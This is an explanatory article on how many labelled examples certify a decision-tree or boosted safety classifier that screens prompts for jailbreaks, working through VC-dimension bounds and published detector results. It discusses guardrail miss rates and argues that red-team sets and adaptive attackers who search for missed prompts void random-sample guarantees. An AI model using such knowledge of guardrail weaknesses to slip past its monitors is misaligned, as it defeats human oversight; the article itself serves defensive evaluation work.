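# How many labelled examples certify a tree-based safety classifier, and when red-team test sets void the guarantee

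## Tree-based safety classifiers and what certifying one means

A guardrail is a classifier that decides whether a prompt, or a language model's reply to it, is harmful and needs blocking or review. In *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) treat the guardrail as an extra checkpoint, so an attack succeeds only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model's safety training. Some guardrails are language models, while others are far smaller programs built from decision trees. Engineers like the tree-based ones because they take little compute to run and retrain.

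Anyone who deploys such a classifier will want to state how often it fails, and the evidence is nearly always a finite set of examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Statistical learning theory gives widely different answers about how many labels are needed, mostly because those answers support different claims.

### From threshold tests to a verdict

A decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules that an algorithm learns from labelled examples (*Decision Trees*, in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn). Each example is a list of numbers called features. The first test compares one feature with a fixed threshold. The example goes left if the number is below the threshold and right otherwise, then meets another test. After a few tests it reaches a leaf, which holds the output, either a label or a number. A tree of depth 4 has at most 15 tests and 16 leaves, so it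 divides the space of possible examples into at most 16 boxes and gives the same output everywhere inside a box.

The learning algorithm is greedy. It tries many splits of the training examples, keeps the one that best separates the labels, and repeats the search inside each part. If this goes on long enough, a tree can reproduce nearly every training label, including the wrong ones, and still do badly on new examples. Tree ensembles are designed largely to reduce this overfitting.

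According to scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, each tree in a random forest is fitted to its own random resample of the training data, and each split is chosen from either all the features or a random subset of them. The trees are usually deep and individually unreliable. Because their mistakes differ, averaging their predicted probabilities cancels some of the error.

Boosting builds shallow trees in sequence, each one fitted to what the sum of the earlier trees still gets wrong. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, introduced the best-known implementation. Every leaf in it carries a score, and the model adds up the scores of the leaves that an example lands in, one per tree. With the usual loss function for yes-or-no labels, the score of a new leaf is

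w = Σ(y − p) / (Σp(1 − p) + λ),

where the sums run over the training examples in that leaf, y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, p is the probability that the ensemble currently assigns, and λ is a constant that holds scores down. Take a leaf with ten prompts, eight of them harmful, all at p = 0.5, and let λ be 1. The score is 3/3.5, or about 0.86. A learning rate of 0.05 then shrinks this to 0.043, so one tree moves the verdict very little and the model needs a few hundred of them. At the end a sigmoid function turns the total score F into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−F)).

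A forest or a boosted model thus outputs a single number, and the guardrail blocks the prompt if that number reaches a threshold τ. The miss rate, which Wang and colleagues call the "Pass Guardrail Rate", is the share of harmful examples that the classifier passes as harmless. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags. Lowering τ can only reduce misses and add false alarms. Many papers report recall, which is one minus the miss rate, and precision, which is the share of flagged examples that are harmful. Precision depends on the share of harmful examples in the test set, so it does not carry over to a population with a different share.

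### Turning text into numbers

Trees need features, so the text of a prompt must first be turned into them. Most current detectors use an embedding, in which a language model converts the prompt into a fixed-length list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, compared three embedding models that produce 1,536, 1,024 and 384 numbers per prompt, and made each number a column in a table. A split might then test whether the 212th number is below 0.03, which is a precise rule, but nobody can say what property of the prompt it tests.

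Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, used interpretable features. Their detector monitors 2-Sigma, a platform on which medical students interview patients played by a language model. "Jailbreak" here covers fairly mild behaviour, such as steering the simulated patient off the task. Six annotators rated each prompt for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and contextual distraction. The team trained small language models to predict those ratings, and used only the four predicted scores as input to a range of classifiers.

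The data set contained 2,302 prompts from 158 conversations. Nguyen and colleagues split it by conversation, so that no conversation appeared in both the training and test sets. They used 2,021 prompts for training and 281, from 11 conversations, for the final test. The published rates imply that 61 of the 281 were jailbreaks. A single decision tree caught 44 of these and raised 32 false alarms, while a random forest caught 50 and raised 17. The forest therefore missed 18% of the jailbreaks, though there is some doubt about the labels, since the annotators had marked "You seem a little disoriented. Does this happen often?" as a jailbreak.

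Features can also describe behaviour over time. In *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, Yu and Guo (2026) give XGBoost features computed from an AI agent's whole session, such as the fraction of the last three turns that used a high-risk tool. They set two thresholds on the score to decide whether to allow, restrict or block the next action. Their evidence so far comes from simulated sessions.

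### The detectors of 2024

Tree-based classifiers for prompt security emerged in the autumn of 2024. *MoJE* (2024), from IBM, describes an ensemble with one simple classifier for each known collection of jailbreaks, each trained against the same harmless prompts. A month later, Ayub and Majumdar published results on 467,057 distinct prompts, 23.5% of them malicious, with 80% used for training and 20% for testing. They reported a precision of 0.867 and a recall of 0.870 for their best model, a random forest.

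Ayub and Majumdar's figures, which include an AUC of only 0.764, are consistent if the 87% recall is an average over both classes, weighted by their size. (AUC measures how well a classifier separates two classes; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The forest would then have missed about 44% of the malicious prompts and flagged about 4% of the benign ones, making it a much weaker guardrail than one that catches 87% of malicious prompts. The 87% cannot be recall in the ordinary sense, which would mean a miss rate of 13%, because a forest with that recall and the reported precision would have a higher AUC.

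In December 2024 Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, reported on work at NVIDIA. They pooled 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks, kept a fifth back, and searched over model sizes. The best forests had 100 trees with a maximum depth of 20, while the best boosted model had 2,048 trees of depth 2. They then ran their leading forest on three sets of prompts:

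| Test set | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The fifth kept back from their own data | 21.9% | 0.9% |
| ToxicChat | 81.3% | 0.2% |
| JailbreakHub | 4.4% | 0.4% |

Every row shows results for the same finished classifier. A miss rate depends on both the classifier and the population it is measured on, so it means very little without the population. Galinkin and Sablotny regard JailbreakHub as the most realistic of the three. They also credit JailbreakHub and the largest part of their training data to the same earlier study, so the good result may be partly due to test data that resembles the training data.

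NVIDIA turned the forest into a product anyway. In its model card, *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, NVIDIA describes the forest as ready for commercial use, reports the JailbreakHub rates alone, and lists training sets that only partly match those in the research paper. NVIDIA was still maintaining the documentation in January 2026. *GuardNet* (2026), a later paper on prompt-attack detection, also cites the JailbreakHub score as evidence that classical methods can beat larger neural networks.

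### Reflex-Guard

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design in enough detail to serve as a worked example. A prompt passes through three stages. First, a preprocessor looks for disguises and decodes any text hidden in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Next, a compact embedding model with 33 million parameters converts the prompt into a vector of 384 numbers, scaled to length 1. Finally, a classifier computes a probability of harm, and the system blocks the prompt if the probability is at least 0.25, a threshold the team chose using validation results.

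Ahmed and colleagues trained seven interchangeable classifiers for the last stage. The XGBoost version has 250 trees of depth 4, so it contains at most 3,750 threshold tests and 4,000 leaves. Each prompt goes through at most 1,000 of those tests. The threshold of 0.25 corresponds to a total score of about −1.1.

The prompts come from five public collections:

| Source | Prompts | Label | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
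| Anthropic Red Team | 13,000, selected from 160,583 | harmful | training |
| AlpacaEval | 13,000 | harmless | training |
| JailbreakBench | 800, expanded from 100 | harmful | test |
| JailbreakHub | 968, left from 1,000 after removal of near-duplicates | harmful | test |
| MultiJail, in Bengali | 800, expanded from 315 | harmful | test |
| AlpacaEval | 2,000 | harmless | test |

This makes 26,000 training prompts and 4,568 test prompts. The team produced the expansions by rewording prompts through paraphrase, synonym substitution, or translation into another language and back.

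On the test, the XGBoost version had a recall of 94.3%, so it would have missed 5.7% of the 2,568 harmful prompts, or about 146. Its precision of 94.0% implies a false-alarm rate between 6% and 8%, depending on what share of the test set was harmful, and the published figures are inconsistent on this. The table describes a test set that is 56% harmful, but the share calculated from accuracy, precision and recall is near 51% for all seven classifiers, which matches the whole pool of 30,568 prompts. The scores may therefore come from a random split of the pool, in which case the test prompts resembled the training prompts more than the table would imply. Ahmed and colleagues do call this test "in-distribution". A different version, built on a boosting method called HistGradientBoosting, scored best, with 95.9% recall, and was the only one tested against three further families of attack. Its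 detection rates in that trial ranged from 0% to 100% at the default threshold.

### What a certificate states

Suppose an operator wants to turn the 5.7% into a promise. Write P for the population of prompts that the promise is about, and f for the finished classifier. The error of f is the probability that it mislabels an example drawn at random from P. If a share π of the population is harmful, then

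error = π × miss rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate.

A guarantee about overall error can be misleading. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything has an error of 0.1% and a miss rate of 100%. Safety claims therefore usually concern the miss rate, and only harmful examples count as evidence for it. Reflex-Guard's test set has 2,568 harmful prompts out of 4,568, and the clinical test has 61 harmful examples out of 281.

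A certificate is a statement that the error rate on a named population is at most ε, made by a method that is wrong with probability at most δ. With ε = 0.05, the claim is that the classifier misses at most 5% of harmful prompts in P. With δ = 0.01, the method would give a false claim at most 1% of the time if it were repeated many times with fresh samples. The δ covers bad luck in the draw of the sample, but not wrong labels or a sample from some other population.

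Standard certificates assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one is drawn separately from the same population. Eight rewordings of one prompt do not satisfy this assumption. A held-out set consists of labelled examples that were not used to train or choose the classifier. A red-team set consists of prompts that people or programs wrote or selected to make a system fail, and Reflex-Guard's harmful prompts all come from collections of roughly this sort. A set can be both held-out and red-team without being an i.i.d. sample of the traffic the operator cares about.

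Certifying a classifier is separate from training a good one. More training prompts may lower the true miss rate, but they do not by themselves establish what it is, so even an excellent classifier has no certificate without suitable test data. A poor classifier can have a valid certificate, for example that it misses at most 60% of harmful prompts. A guardrail that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, and no testing is needed to know this.

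There are three main answers to how many labels a certificate takes. Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) theory gives a bound that holds simultaneously for every tree the labels could have selected. The number of labels it requires rises with the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that such trees can label in every possible way. The held-out approach fixes one finished classifier and then counts its mistakes on fresh labels, so the number required depends on ε, δ and the mistakes observed, regardless of how many trees the classifier contains. The adversarial view is that no random sample can certify a guardrail against an attacker, because the attacker searches for prompts the guardrail misses and can send those every time.

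## How many labellings a class of trees can produce

A threshold can take infinitely many values, so even the class of trees with one split is infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by looking only at the trees' verdicts on a fixed list of examples. They treated two trees that agree on every example in the list as the same, and counted the different labellings the class can produce, where a labelling marks each example as harmful or harmless. When a class can produce more labellings, some tree in it is more likely to fit the labels by luck, so a guarantee covering the whole class needs more labelled examples.

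### Shattering, the growth function and the VC dimension

The growth function of a class, τ(m), is the largest number of different labellings that its classifiers can give to m examples. With two labels, it cannot exceed 2^m. A class shatters a set of m examples if it can produce all 2^m labellings of that set, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, a class of VC dimension 11 shatters at least one set of 11 examples, though not necessarily every such set, and no set of 12.

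A decision stump is a tree with one split and two leaves. If its only feature is the length of the prompt, for example, the prompts are points on a line, and the stump cuts the line once and labels each side. It can produce all four labellings of two points. With three points, it cannot label the middle one harmful and the outer two harmless, or the reverse, so it produces only six of the eight labellings and its VC dimension is 2. For m points, there are m − 1 places to cut and two ways to give the sides different labels, plus the two labellings that treat every point alike, so τ(m) = 2m.

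With a second feature, the prompts become points on a plane. If A is on the left, C is on the right, and B is between them but higher than both, one vertical cut separates A from the others, another separates C, and a horizontal cut separates B. Those are all the ways to divide three points into two groups, so the stump shatters the set. Four points have seven such divisions, but a stump with two features can make at most six cuts, three per feature, so the VC dimension is 3.

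The VC dimension also limits the growth function for larger samples. This is the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah each published in 1972, shortly after Vapnik and Chervonenkis had found it. In the form used in *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits* (2026), a class of VC dimension v satisfies

τ(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,v) ≤ (em/v)^v for m ≥ v,

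where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i examples from m, and e is about 2.718. Up to m = v the number of labellings may double with every new example. Beyond that point it can grow only like a power of m, while the number of conceivable labellings goes on doubling. Without this change of pace, no finite sample could tell anyone much about a whole class at once.

### One split on 384 features

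Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2022), in *Generalization Properties of Decision Trees on Real-valued and Categorical Features*, found the exact VC dimension of a stump that may choose among ℓ real-valued features. It is the largest d for which

2ℓ ≥ C(d, ⌊d/2⌋),

where the right-hand side is the central binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose half of d points (rounding down if d is odd).

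The reason the VC dimension cannot be higher is fairly simple. Each feature sorts the d points into an order, and a cut after the kth point separates the k lowest from the rest. A particular group of k points can be split off only if some feature places the whole group at the bottom or top of its order. Each feature can therefore split off at most two groups of size k, and ℓ features at most 2ℓ. There are C(d,k) such groups, and this number is largest when k is half of d, so the even divisions limit how large d can be. It is harder to show that the condition is also sufficient, because this requires ℓ orderings that together split off every group. Leboeuf and his co-authors used graph theory to prove that such orderings exist.

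An embedding with 384 numbers gives 2ℓ = 768. This is more than C(11,5) = 462 but less than C(12,6) = 924, so the VC dimension is 11. Twelve points can be divided into two sixes in 462 ways, and each feature can produce only one of them, so 384 features are too few. The stump can still produce up to 3,892 of the 4,096 labellings. Scaling each embedding to length 1, as Reflex-Guard does, doesn't change the VC dimension, because 231 features are enough to shatter 11 points and the others can be set to give each vector length 1.

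Capacity depends on the exact form of the test. Gey (2012), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Axis-Parallel Cuts*, had already solved the case in which the low side of the cut always gets the same label. The condition is ℓ ≥ C(d, ⌊d/2⌋), without the factor 2, which gives 10 for 384 features. For yes-or-no features, Yıldız proves in *VC-Dimension of Univariate Decision Trees* that the VC dimension is ⌊log₂(ℓ + 1)⌋ + 1, or 9. All of these grow logarithmically with the number of features. A half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary at any angle, has VC dimension ℓ + 1, or 385. Logistic regression draws such a boundary, so its VC dimension is far higher than that of a stump on the same embedding.

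The VC dimension summarises the growth function and can lose much of its information. For 1,000 examples and 384 features, the growth function of a stump is exactly 2 + 2 × 384 × 999 = 767,234, but the Sauer–Shelah lemma with v = 11 only limits it to about 2 × 10^26. Leboeuf and colleagues recommend using the growth function directly wherever it is known.

### Trees as machines for dividing data

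For trees with more splits there is no exact formula, but Leboeuf and colleagues derived an upper bound by counting the ways a tree can group examples, ignoring the labels. A tree sorts m examples into its leaves, and labelling the leaves combines them into a harmful group and a harmless group. π(m) is the largest number of ways a tree of a given shape can divide m examples into two non-empty groups, regardless of which group is harmful. Each division gives two labellings, and leaving the examples undivided gives two more, so τ(m) = 2 + 2π(m). To shatter m examples, the tree must achieve all 2^(m−1) − 1 possible divisions.

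This makes it possible to build the count up from the subtrees. Suppose the first split sends k examples to the left subtree and m − k to the right. There are at most 2ℓ ways to do this, for the same reason as with a stump, and never more than C(m,k). What happens next depends on the subtrees:

- If neither subtree divides its share, the only division is left against right.
- If one subtree divides its share in two, the undivided share can join either part, which gives two divisions for each one that the subtree makes.
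- If both do so, their parts can pair up in two ways.

For a tree with more examples than leaves, the bound is therefore

π(m) ≤ Σ min{2ℓ, C(m,k)} × [1 + 2π_l(k) + 2π_r(m − k) + 2π_l(k)π_r(m − k)],

where π_l and π_r are the same quantity for the left and right subtrees, and the sum runs over the values of k that leave each subtree at least as many examples as it has leaves. If the two subtrees have the same shape, the bound is half as large, because each division turns up twice, once in mirror image. A computer can evaluate this from the bottom of the tree upwards, and the VC dimension is no more than the last m at which the bound still reaches 2^(m−1) − 1.

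The coefficients in the bracket add up to 7, so each split multiplies the count by at most 14ℓm. A tree with L leaves has N = L − 1 splits, so π(m) ≤ (14ℓm)^N. For such trees to shatter m examples, this bound must be at least 2^(m−1) − 1. Taking logarithms shows that m is at most about N log₂(14ℓm). Since m appears on the right only inside a logarithm, the solution is of order N log(Nℓ). The VC dimension is therefore O(L log(Lℓ)), or at most a constant times L log(Lℓ). Roughly, each split adds to the VC dimension the logarithm of the number of places where the split could go.

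Several earlier papers had worked toward this result. In 1997 Mansour stated, without proof, that a tree with N splits on ℓ yes-or-no features has a VC dimension between the order of N and the order of N log ℓ. In 2002 Maimon and Rokach proved bounds on the VC dimension of oblivious trees, in which every split at the same level tests the same feature. In 2009 Aslan, Yıldız and Alpaydın wrote a program that finds the exact VC dimension by exhaustive search. It works only for small trees with few features, so they estimated the rest with a regression fitted to the exact values.

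Yıldız then proved lower bounds. With yes-or-no features, the VC dimension of a tree is at least the sum of the VC dimensions of its two subtrees, each computed with one feature fewer, because the root can use that feature to send each subtree its own set of examples. On trees with three or four features, the bound was never more than 1 below the value from exhaustive search. Yıldız's earlier conference version, *On the VC-Dimension of Univariate Decision Trees*, reports that the two agreed in about 70% of cases. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand later gave the first upper bound for real-valued features and trees of a fixed shape.

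### A complete tree of depth 4

For a specific tree, a cruder count is easy to do by hand and gives a usable number. A complete tree of depth 4 has 15 splits and 16 leaves. Each split picks one of 384 features and a threshold. On m examples, thresholds that fall between the same two neighbouring values have the same effect, so each feature offers m − 1 real cuts. There are also two trivial outcomes, in which everything goes left or everything goes right. The total is 384(m − 1) + 2, which is less than 384m. The leaves can take 2^16 combinations of labels. Altogether,

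τ(m) ≤ 2^16 × (384m)^15.

If the tree shatters m examples, this must be at least 2^m, or equivalently

m ≤ 16 + 15 log₂(384m).

The condition holds at m = 265, where the right-hand side is 265.5, but fails at m = 266, where it is 265.6. The VC dimension is therefore at most 265.

A lower bound comes from Yıldız's construction for real-valued features. It reserves one feature for the upper splits, which use it to send a separate group of examples to each of the eight splits at the bottom. Yıldız credits each bottom split with ⌊log₂ 384⌋ + 1 = 9 examples, which makes 72. The exact result for stumps improves on this. A bottom split with the remaining 383 features can still shatter 11 examples, so the whole tree shatters at least 88. Applying both arguments to other depths gives the following limits for 384 features:

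| Depth | Splits | Leaves | VC dimension at least | VC dimension at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 22 | 46 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 44 | 116 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 88 | 265 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 176 | 582 |

For depth 1 the true value is 11, so the crude count is 3 too high. The count gets looser with depth, partly because it assumes that all m examples reach every split, when only some reach the lower ones. At depth 4 the upper and lower limits are still only a factor of three apart.

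The upper limit depends much more on depth than on the length of the embedding. Going from depth 4 to depth 5 more than doubles it. Quadrupling the number of features to 1,536, the size of the largest embedding Ayub and Majumdar tried, raises it only from 265 to 298, because each of the 15 splits needs two more bits.

Published bounds on the VC dimension can be much looser than a direct calculation. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives a bound of 10 × 2^h × (h + log₂ ℓ) for trees of height at most h on ℓ features, or about 2,014 for height 4 and 384 features. Its proof starts from the inequality (14ℓm)^N ≥ 2^m, and solving that numerically gives about 310. The gap comes from simplifying the inequality into a formula. The numerical solution is better for estimating how many labels are needed, because that number grows with the VC dimension.

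### Adding 250 trees together

A boosted model adds up scores from its leaves, so its capacity depends on which labellings a weighted sum of leaves can produce as well as on where the splits fall. The XGBoost model that Ahmed and colleagues built has up to 3,750 splits in its 250 trees of depth 4, and counting its possible labellings takes two steps.

The first step is to fix all the splits. By the same reasoning as for a single tree, the splits can route m examples through the 250 trees in at most (384m)^3,750 ways.

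The second step is to count the labellings that the leaf scores can produce once the routes are fixed. A list of zeros and ones can record which leaves an example lands in. Each example lands in exactly one of the 16 leaves of each tree, so 15 entries per tree determine the last one, and the list needs 250 × 15 = 3,750 entries. The total score is a weighted sum of these entries plus a constant, and the model flags the example if the score reaches a threshold. Rules of this form are half-spaces in 3,750 dimensions, which have VC dimension 3,751. The Sauer–Shelah lemma therefore limits them to at most (em/3,751)^3,751 labellings for each way of routing the m examples.

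Multiplying the two numbers gives

τ(m) ≤ (384m)^3,750 × (em/3,751)^3,751,

and a shattered set of m examples would require

m ≤ 3,750 log₂(384m) + 3,751 log₂(em/3,751).

The largest solution is about 119,600, of which about 95,400 comes from the choice of splits and 24,100 from the leaf scores. The bound covers every set of leaf scores, including many that XGBoost's formula would never produce. It also covers every learning rate and decision threshold, so moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 after looking at the data does not enlarge the class.

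The VC dimension of the boosted class is between 11,000 and about 119,600, at least 41 times the limit for a single tree of the same depth. The lower bound comes from a construction similar to Yıldız's, which reserves one feature and divides its range into 250 intervals, one for each tree. A tree's first split goes in the middle of its interval, and the next two cut off everything outside, which gets a score of zero. Each half of the interval then has room for one more routing split and two bottom splits, and each bottom split can shatter 11 examples. The trees don't interfere with one another, so they can shatter 44 examples each and 11,000 in all.

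*Boosting Simple Learners* (Alon, Gonen and colleagues, 2020) proves a general bound with the same order of growth as the count above. If T classifiers from a class of VC dimension v are combined by a rule from a class of VC dimension g, the resulting class has VC dimension at most a constant times (Tv + g) log T. For a weighted vote, g is at most T + 1. With T = 250 and v = 265, Tv + g is therefore at most 66,501, before multiplying by the logarithm and the constant. The theorem assumes that each tree casts a yes-or-no vote, but XGBoost's leaves carry graded scores, so the separate count above is still needed for Reflex-Guard.

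In both calculations, capacity rises with the number of trees, T. But in boosting, adding trees often does not reduce accuracy on new data, so theorists have looked for a measure of capacity that does not depend on T. The usual candidate is based on the margin. Suppose the trees' voting weights add up to 1. The margin on an example is the total weight of the trees that vote for the correct label minus the total weight of those that vote against it, so a margin of 0.1 means that the correct label won by 55% to 45%. The γ-VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that weighted votes can label in every possible way with a margin of at least γ on each example. At γ = 1, it is the ordinary VC dimension of the class of individual trees.

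da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026), in *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*, proved that the γ-VC dimension is at most a constant times v/γ², however many classifiers vote. They also showed that some classes come within a constant factor of this limit. Stumps behave differently. Their ordinary VC dimension grows only like the logarithm of the number of features, but when ℓ is below 1/γ² their γ-VC dimension grows like √ℓ/γ, apart from logarithmic factors. With 384 features and a margin of 0.05, √ℓ/γ is about 392, while a single stump has VC dimension 11. The simplicity of the individual rules is thus a poor guide to what a vote among them can express.

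For depth-4 trees and a margin of 0.1, the general limit is 26,500 times an unspecified constant, so it improves on 119,600 only if that constant is below about 4.5. da Cunha and colleagues also have a sharper bound for axis-parallel boxes, the shapes that leaves cut out, but it contains log(1/γ) raised to the power ℓ − ½, which makes it too large to be useful at ℓ = 384. More importantly, a margin bound requires a large margin on the training examples, which the 119,600 figure does not. Ahmed and colleagues report no margins, and a model that misclassifies some training prompts has negative margins on those.

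### When the data choose the shape

All the tree results so far fix the tree's shape in advance and fit only the features, thresholds and labels to the data. Learning algorithms also fit the shape, because they use the data to decide which nodes to split. The number of labellings this adds depends on the limits the engineer set beforehand.

When depth is limited, allowing trees to stop early does not increase the count. A tree that stops early is equivalent to a complete tree in which some splits send every example the same way, and the count already includes those splits. The figure of 265 therefore holds for every tree of depth at most 4, and 119,600 for every sum of 250 such trees.

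With a limit on the number of leaves, the bound has to cover many shapes at once. There are 9,694,845 binary trees with 16 leaves if left and right count as different. Multiplying the number of labellings by this figure looks drastic, but only its logarithm enters the inequality, which becomes

m ≤ 16 + log₂(9,694,845) + 15 log₂(384m).

The solution rises from 265 to 290. The number of tree shapes grows at most exponentially with the number of leaves, so its logarithm adds at most a constant per leaf and the order remains L log(Lℓ). *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) therefore uses that order for the class of all trees of a given size.

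If the number of leaves is unlimited, the VC dimension is infinite, since a large enough tree can give every example its own leaf. One remedy is to divide the allowed failure probability δ among the tree shapes before seeing any data. Leboeuf and colleagues give trees with L leaves a share of 6/(π²L²), so that the shares add up to 1, and split each share equally among the shapes with that many leaves. They treat mirror images as the same shape, which leaves 98 shapes with ten leaves and 10,905 with sixteen. The penalty for a tree with 16 leaves is then the same as if its class could produce 4.6 million times as many labellings. This adds about 22 bits, little more than one extra split would add. The penalty depends on the tree the algorithm returns, so a small tree gets a better bound even if the algorithm could have grown a large one.

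Limiting a tree's rank, which is the depth of the largest complete tree that fits inside it, restricts the class far less than limiting its depth, because a tree of low rank can still be deep and have a huge number of leaves. Simon proved in 1991 that trees of rank at most r on ℓ yes-or-no features have a VC dimension of exactly C(ℓ,0) + C(ℓ,1) + … + C(ℓ,r). For r = 4 and ℓ = 384, this is 901,318,881. Complete trees of depth 4 also have rank 4, but their VC dimension on the same features is at most 144, because there are only 2^16 × 384^15 ways to fill one in.

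Random forests tend to have the same problem. The forest that Ahmed and colleagues trained has 500 trees and no stated depth limit, but each leaf must hold at least two training examples. With 26,000 training prompts, one tree could have up to 13,000 leaves. Repeating the count for 500 trees of that size and any shape gives a bound of about 300 million. More training data would not help, because doubling the number of prompts would double the maximum number of leaves and slightly more than double the bound.

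## The case for a guarantee that covers the whole class of trees

A tree's accuracy on its training examples is biased evidence, because the learning algorithm picked the tree for that accuracy. The VC bound avoids this bias because it covers every tree in the class, including the one the algorithm picks.

Because the guarantee covers every tree in the class, the same labelled examples can both train the tree and certify it, so nobody has to set any aside. The engineer may search greedily, start again, or change a split by hand after looking at the mistakes, provided the final tree belongs to a class chosen before anyone saw the labels. The bound gets worse as the class gets larger, which is a reason to prefer small trees.

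### The ghost sample

The proof goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Its simplest version covers a tree that makes no mistakes on its m training labels. The aim is to show that, with high probability, every tree in the class whose error on the population is above ε makes at least one mistake on those labels.

A tree's true error depends on the whole population. To work with a finite set of examples instead, the proof introduces a hypothetical second sample of m labelled examples, called the ghost sample. If m is at least 8/ε, a bad tree has at least an even chance of making εm/2 or more mistakes on the ghost sample. So the probability that some bad tree makes no mistakes on the training sample is at most twice the probability that some tree makes no mistakes on the training sample and at least εm/2 on the ghost sample.

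The next step, symmetrisation, relies on all 2m examples coming from the same population, so that chance alone determines which sample each one lands in. We can therefore keep the 2m examples fixed and split them at random into two halves. If a tree mislabels at least εm/2 of them, the probability that every mistake falls in the ghost half is at most 2^(−εm/2), the probability that εm/2 fair coin tosses all come up heads.

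That takes care of one pattern of verdicts. The class can produce at most τ(2m) patterns on 2m examples, and the chance that at least one of them hides its mistakes is no more than the sum of the separate chances. Altogether,

probability that a bad tree has a clean record ≤ 2 × τ(2m) × 2^(−εm/2).

For trees of depth 4 on 384 features, with ε = 5% and 15,000 training labels, a bad tree goes undetected only if 375 mistakes all fall outside the training set, which has a probability of at most 2^(−375). The trees can produce fewer than 2^368 labellings of 30,000 examples. The product is at most 2^(−6), or 1.6%, so 15,000 labels are enough for δ = 5%. The probability that the training set misses all the mistakes shrinks exponentially as labels are added, so for any class of finite VC dimension, enough labels bring the product below δ.

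Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, gives the same bound in terms of the VC dimension d. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class that fits all m training labels has an error of at most

(2/m) × [d log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ)].

With d = 265, the upper limit for depth 4, this takes about 120,000 labels to reach 5%. That is eight times as many as the direct count, because the Sauer–Shelah bound is loose here.

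### Labels for a tree of depth 4

Real trees usually make some training mistakes. For their own work, Leboeuf and colleagues chose a theorem that John Shawe-Taylor and co-authors published in 1998, which allows for this. With probability at least 1 − δ, every tree that makes k mistakes on m training labels has an error of at most

(1/m) × [2k + 4 ln(4τ(2m) / (δ q_k p_d))].

Here p_d is the share of δ that the user gives to the tree's class in advance, as in the previous section, and q_k is a similar share for the number of mistakes.

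Suppose there is only one class, the complete trees of depth 4, and the whole of δ = 5% goes to the case of no mistakes. Putting in the count from the previous section, τ(2m) ≤ 2^16 × (768m)^15, turns the bound into

(4/m) × (115.1 + 15 ln m).

The bound falls to 5% at about 21,000 labels and to 1% at about 116,000. These numbers are higher than in the simpler proof because the theorem also covers trees that make mistakes. Extra choices by the engineer require few additional labels. For example, trying ten embedding models of the same length means dividing δ by ten, which adds about 200 labels to the 21,000.

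These figures are for overall error. For the miss rate, all 21,000 labelled examples would have to be harmful prompts. Reflex-Guard's training set has 13,000 harmful prompts. If these were an i.i.d. sample of the operator's harmful traffic, and a depth-4 tree caught them all, the bound on its miss rate would be 7.9%.

Each mistake on the m training prompts adds 2/m to the bound. If a depth-4 tree mislabelled 10% of 26,000 training prompts, its bound would be about 24%. Doubling the observed error rate contributes 20 points, and the capacity of the class contributes the other 4.

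The bound gives no information about the XGBoost model that Ahmed and colleagues trained on 26,000 prompts. The proof uses 2m = 52,000 examples, which is below the upper limit of about 119,600 on the model's VC dimension, so the count does not rule out that 250 trees of depth 4 might label all 52,000 examples in every possible way. Setting τ(2m) to 2^52,000 gives an error of at most 555%, even if the model made no training mistakes. A sharper count could not bring the bound below 100%, because the VC dimension is at least 11,000 and a growth function of only 2^11,000 would still give 117%. With the existing count, the bound for a model with no training mistakes first drops below 100% at about 388,000 labels and reaches 5% at about 9.7 million.

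### Choosing a smaller tree

Mansour and McAllester, in *Generalization Bounds for Decision Trees*, start from a simple bound that shows how size enters. With probability at least 1 − δ, every tree T satisfies

error ≤ training error + √((|T| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

where |T| is the length in bits of a description of the tree, in a code chosen before seeing the data. Their code takes 2 + 3n bits for a tree with n splits, plus the bits that name each test. Naming one of 384 features takes 9 bits, and naming one of 1,024 preset thresholds takes 10. A complete tree of depth 4 therefore takes 332 bits, and with 26,000 labels and δ = 5% the penalty is 6.7 percentage points. At depth 5 the description grows to 684 bits and the penalty to 9.6 points. By this bound, the deeper tree is worth having only if it lowers the training error by at least 2.9 points. Writing out all 250 trees of the XGBoost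 model takes 83,000 bits without the leaf scores, and the penalty is then over 100 points.

Leboeuf and colleagues tested whether a bound of this kind can be used to pick good trees. They used 25 public data sets of 100 to 8,124 examples and split each at random 25 times, with 85% for training and the rest for testing. For each split, they grew a tree greedily until it had 75 leaves or fitted the training data perfectly, then pruned it in several ways.

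The paper's pruning method uses the Shawe-Taylor bound. It tries replacing each split with its left subtree, its right subtree or a single leaf, keeps the change that gives the lowest bound, and stops when no change lowers the bound. Kearns and Mansour's 1998 method also relies on a bound that covers the whole class of trees, but it could handle only yes-or-no features until a growth function for real-valued features became available. The two standard methods were cost-complexity pruning, which uses cross-validation to set a penalty per leaf, and reduced-error pruning, which holds back some of the training data to decide what to cut.

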